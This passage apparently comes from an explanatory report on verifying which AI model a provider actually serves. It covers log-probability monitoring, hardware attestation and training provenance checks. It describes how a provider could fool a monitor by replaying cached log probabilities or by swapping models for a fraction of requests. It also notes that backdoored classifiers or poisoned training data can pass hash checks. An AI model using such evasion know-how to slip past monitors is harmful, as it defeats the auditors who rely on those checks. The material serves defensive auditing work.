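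A provider that wanted to fool the monitor could store the old model's log probabilities for short prompts and return those. Chauvin and colleagues point out that storing them for every possible prompt would take far too much memory. The auditor could switch to longer prompts, but monitoring would then cost more.

Partial substitution is a simpler way to avoid detection. Suppose the provider starts sending a tenth of requests to another model. Each token's average log probability then moves by only a tenth of the difference between the two models, so the test statistic *S* is about a tenth of what a full swap would produce. In their study of commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues recorded a change only if *S* was above 1.0. To be recorded, this partial swap would need a full difference of more than 10, meaning a typical token's probability would differ between the models by a factor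 of more than 22,000. An auditor who looked at the individual readings might still notice that one in ten was very different from the rest, but this would not show up in the averages.

The retailer can therefore use log probability tracking to detect an honest provider's updates, but it can't rely on the method to expose a cheating provider. To rule out cheating, it needs evidence about the machine that produces the answers.

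### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement about what is running there, called an attestation. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could build a model endpoint this way:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine inside the sealed area. It needs a processor and a graphics chip that both support this protection, such as NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell chips, with an encrypted connection between them.
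2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. This hash is called the measurement. It also covers a small program that checks the rest of the software on the disk.
3. The program that serves the model hashes the weights and checks that they match the hash on record for that model's name.
4. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys inside the sealed area. Customers use the public key to set up an encrypted connection that the provider can't intercept.
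5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement.
6. The customer verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the published value for the approved software, and checks that the connection uses the right key.

Without the check on the key, a provider could show the customer a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

The serving software has to be open source so that outsiders can confirm which code the published measurement corresponds to, but the model can stay private. Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open-weight model. With a private model, customers can still confirm that the same name always goes with the same hash, which would make the retailer's dated model name almost as reliable as a pinned file.

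Cai and colleagues measured the cost of the protection with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card:

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

Providers normally handle many requests together, and with 64 at once, the protected server produced only about 3% fewer tokens per second. The delay before the first token grew by 16%, or 11 milliseconds, which would make no difference to someone chatting with the retailer's assistant. But the largest hosted models run on many graphics cards, and a test on one card can't show how much the protection would slow them down.

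Cost is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues point to adoption, which requires providers to have suitable hardware and be willing to offer attestation. Some may not want to publish their serving software. A small customer like the retailer can ask for attestation but has little power to insist on it.

Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs could remove that need by showing mathematically that a certain model produced an answer, but they are still far too slow for a chat assistant. Chauvin and colleagues note that one proof system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

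### A genuine model can still be unsafe

A valid report shows that the expected software and weights are running, but not that they are safe. A classifier with a hidden backdoor would still match its published hash.

Faulty software can also pass attestation. If Anthropic had offered attestation in August 2025, servers with the compiler bug could still have produced valid reports, because they were running the software Anthropic had intended to install. Attestation might have revealed the routing error, which sent requests to servers with a different configuration, but only if the measurement covered that configuration.

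The report also covers only the sealed machine, so a provider could run its safety classifiers or request router elsewhere and change them without affecting the measurement. The retailer would need to ask which parts of the service the report covers.

Attestation would still help the retailer decide when to retest. Any update to the measured software changes the measurement, even if the provider doesn't announce it. The retailer's software could refuse to connect until the team had run the usual tests and accepted the new value. If updates were frequent, though, it might start accepting new values without testing.

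### Verifying how a model was made

Retraining a model can't confirm how it was made, so Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking every deterministic step by hash and relying on a signed statement only for the training.

Suppose the publisher of the retailer's classifier filtered a public dataset, trained the classifier on the result, and then quantized the weights. An auditor with the original dataset can repeat the filtering and compare hashes, which would reveal any examples added afterwards. The auditor can also quantize the original weights and check that the result matches the published file. This may require the same software versions, because different drivers and libraries can change the arithmetic. For the training step, the auditor has only the publisher's signed statement that a certain program trained the classifier on that data.

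At the training step, the proposal requires the auditor to trust whoever signs, a weakness that Cesarano and Monperrus criticise in existing signing frameworks. Such trust can be misplaced, as when LiteLLM's official pipeline signed malware. The proposal is still an improvement, because a mismatched hash would reveal tampering at any other step.

They mention two ways to strengthen the training step. One is to work out how much the results of honest training runs vary, then check whether the published model falls within that range. This might miss a backdoor that reacts only to one rare phrase, since the model would otherwise behave normally. The other way is to train the model on protected hardware that signs a record of the process. The auditor would then no longer have to trust whoever operates the machines, but the record would still be valid if the training data had been poisoned beforehand.

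According to Cesarano and Monperrus, neither approach yet works at the scale of the largest training runs. A small classifier like the retailer's would be a more realistic place to start, since an auditor could afford to retrain it several times.
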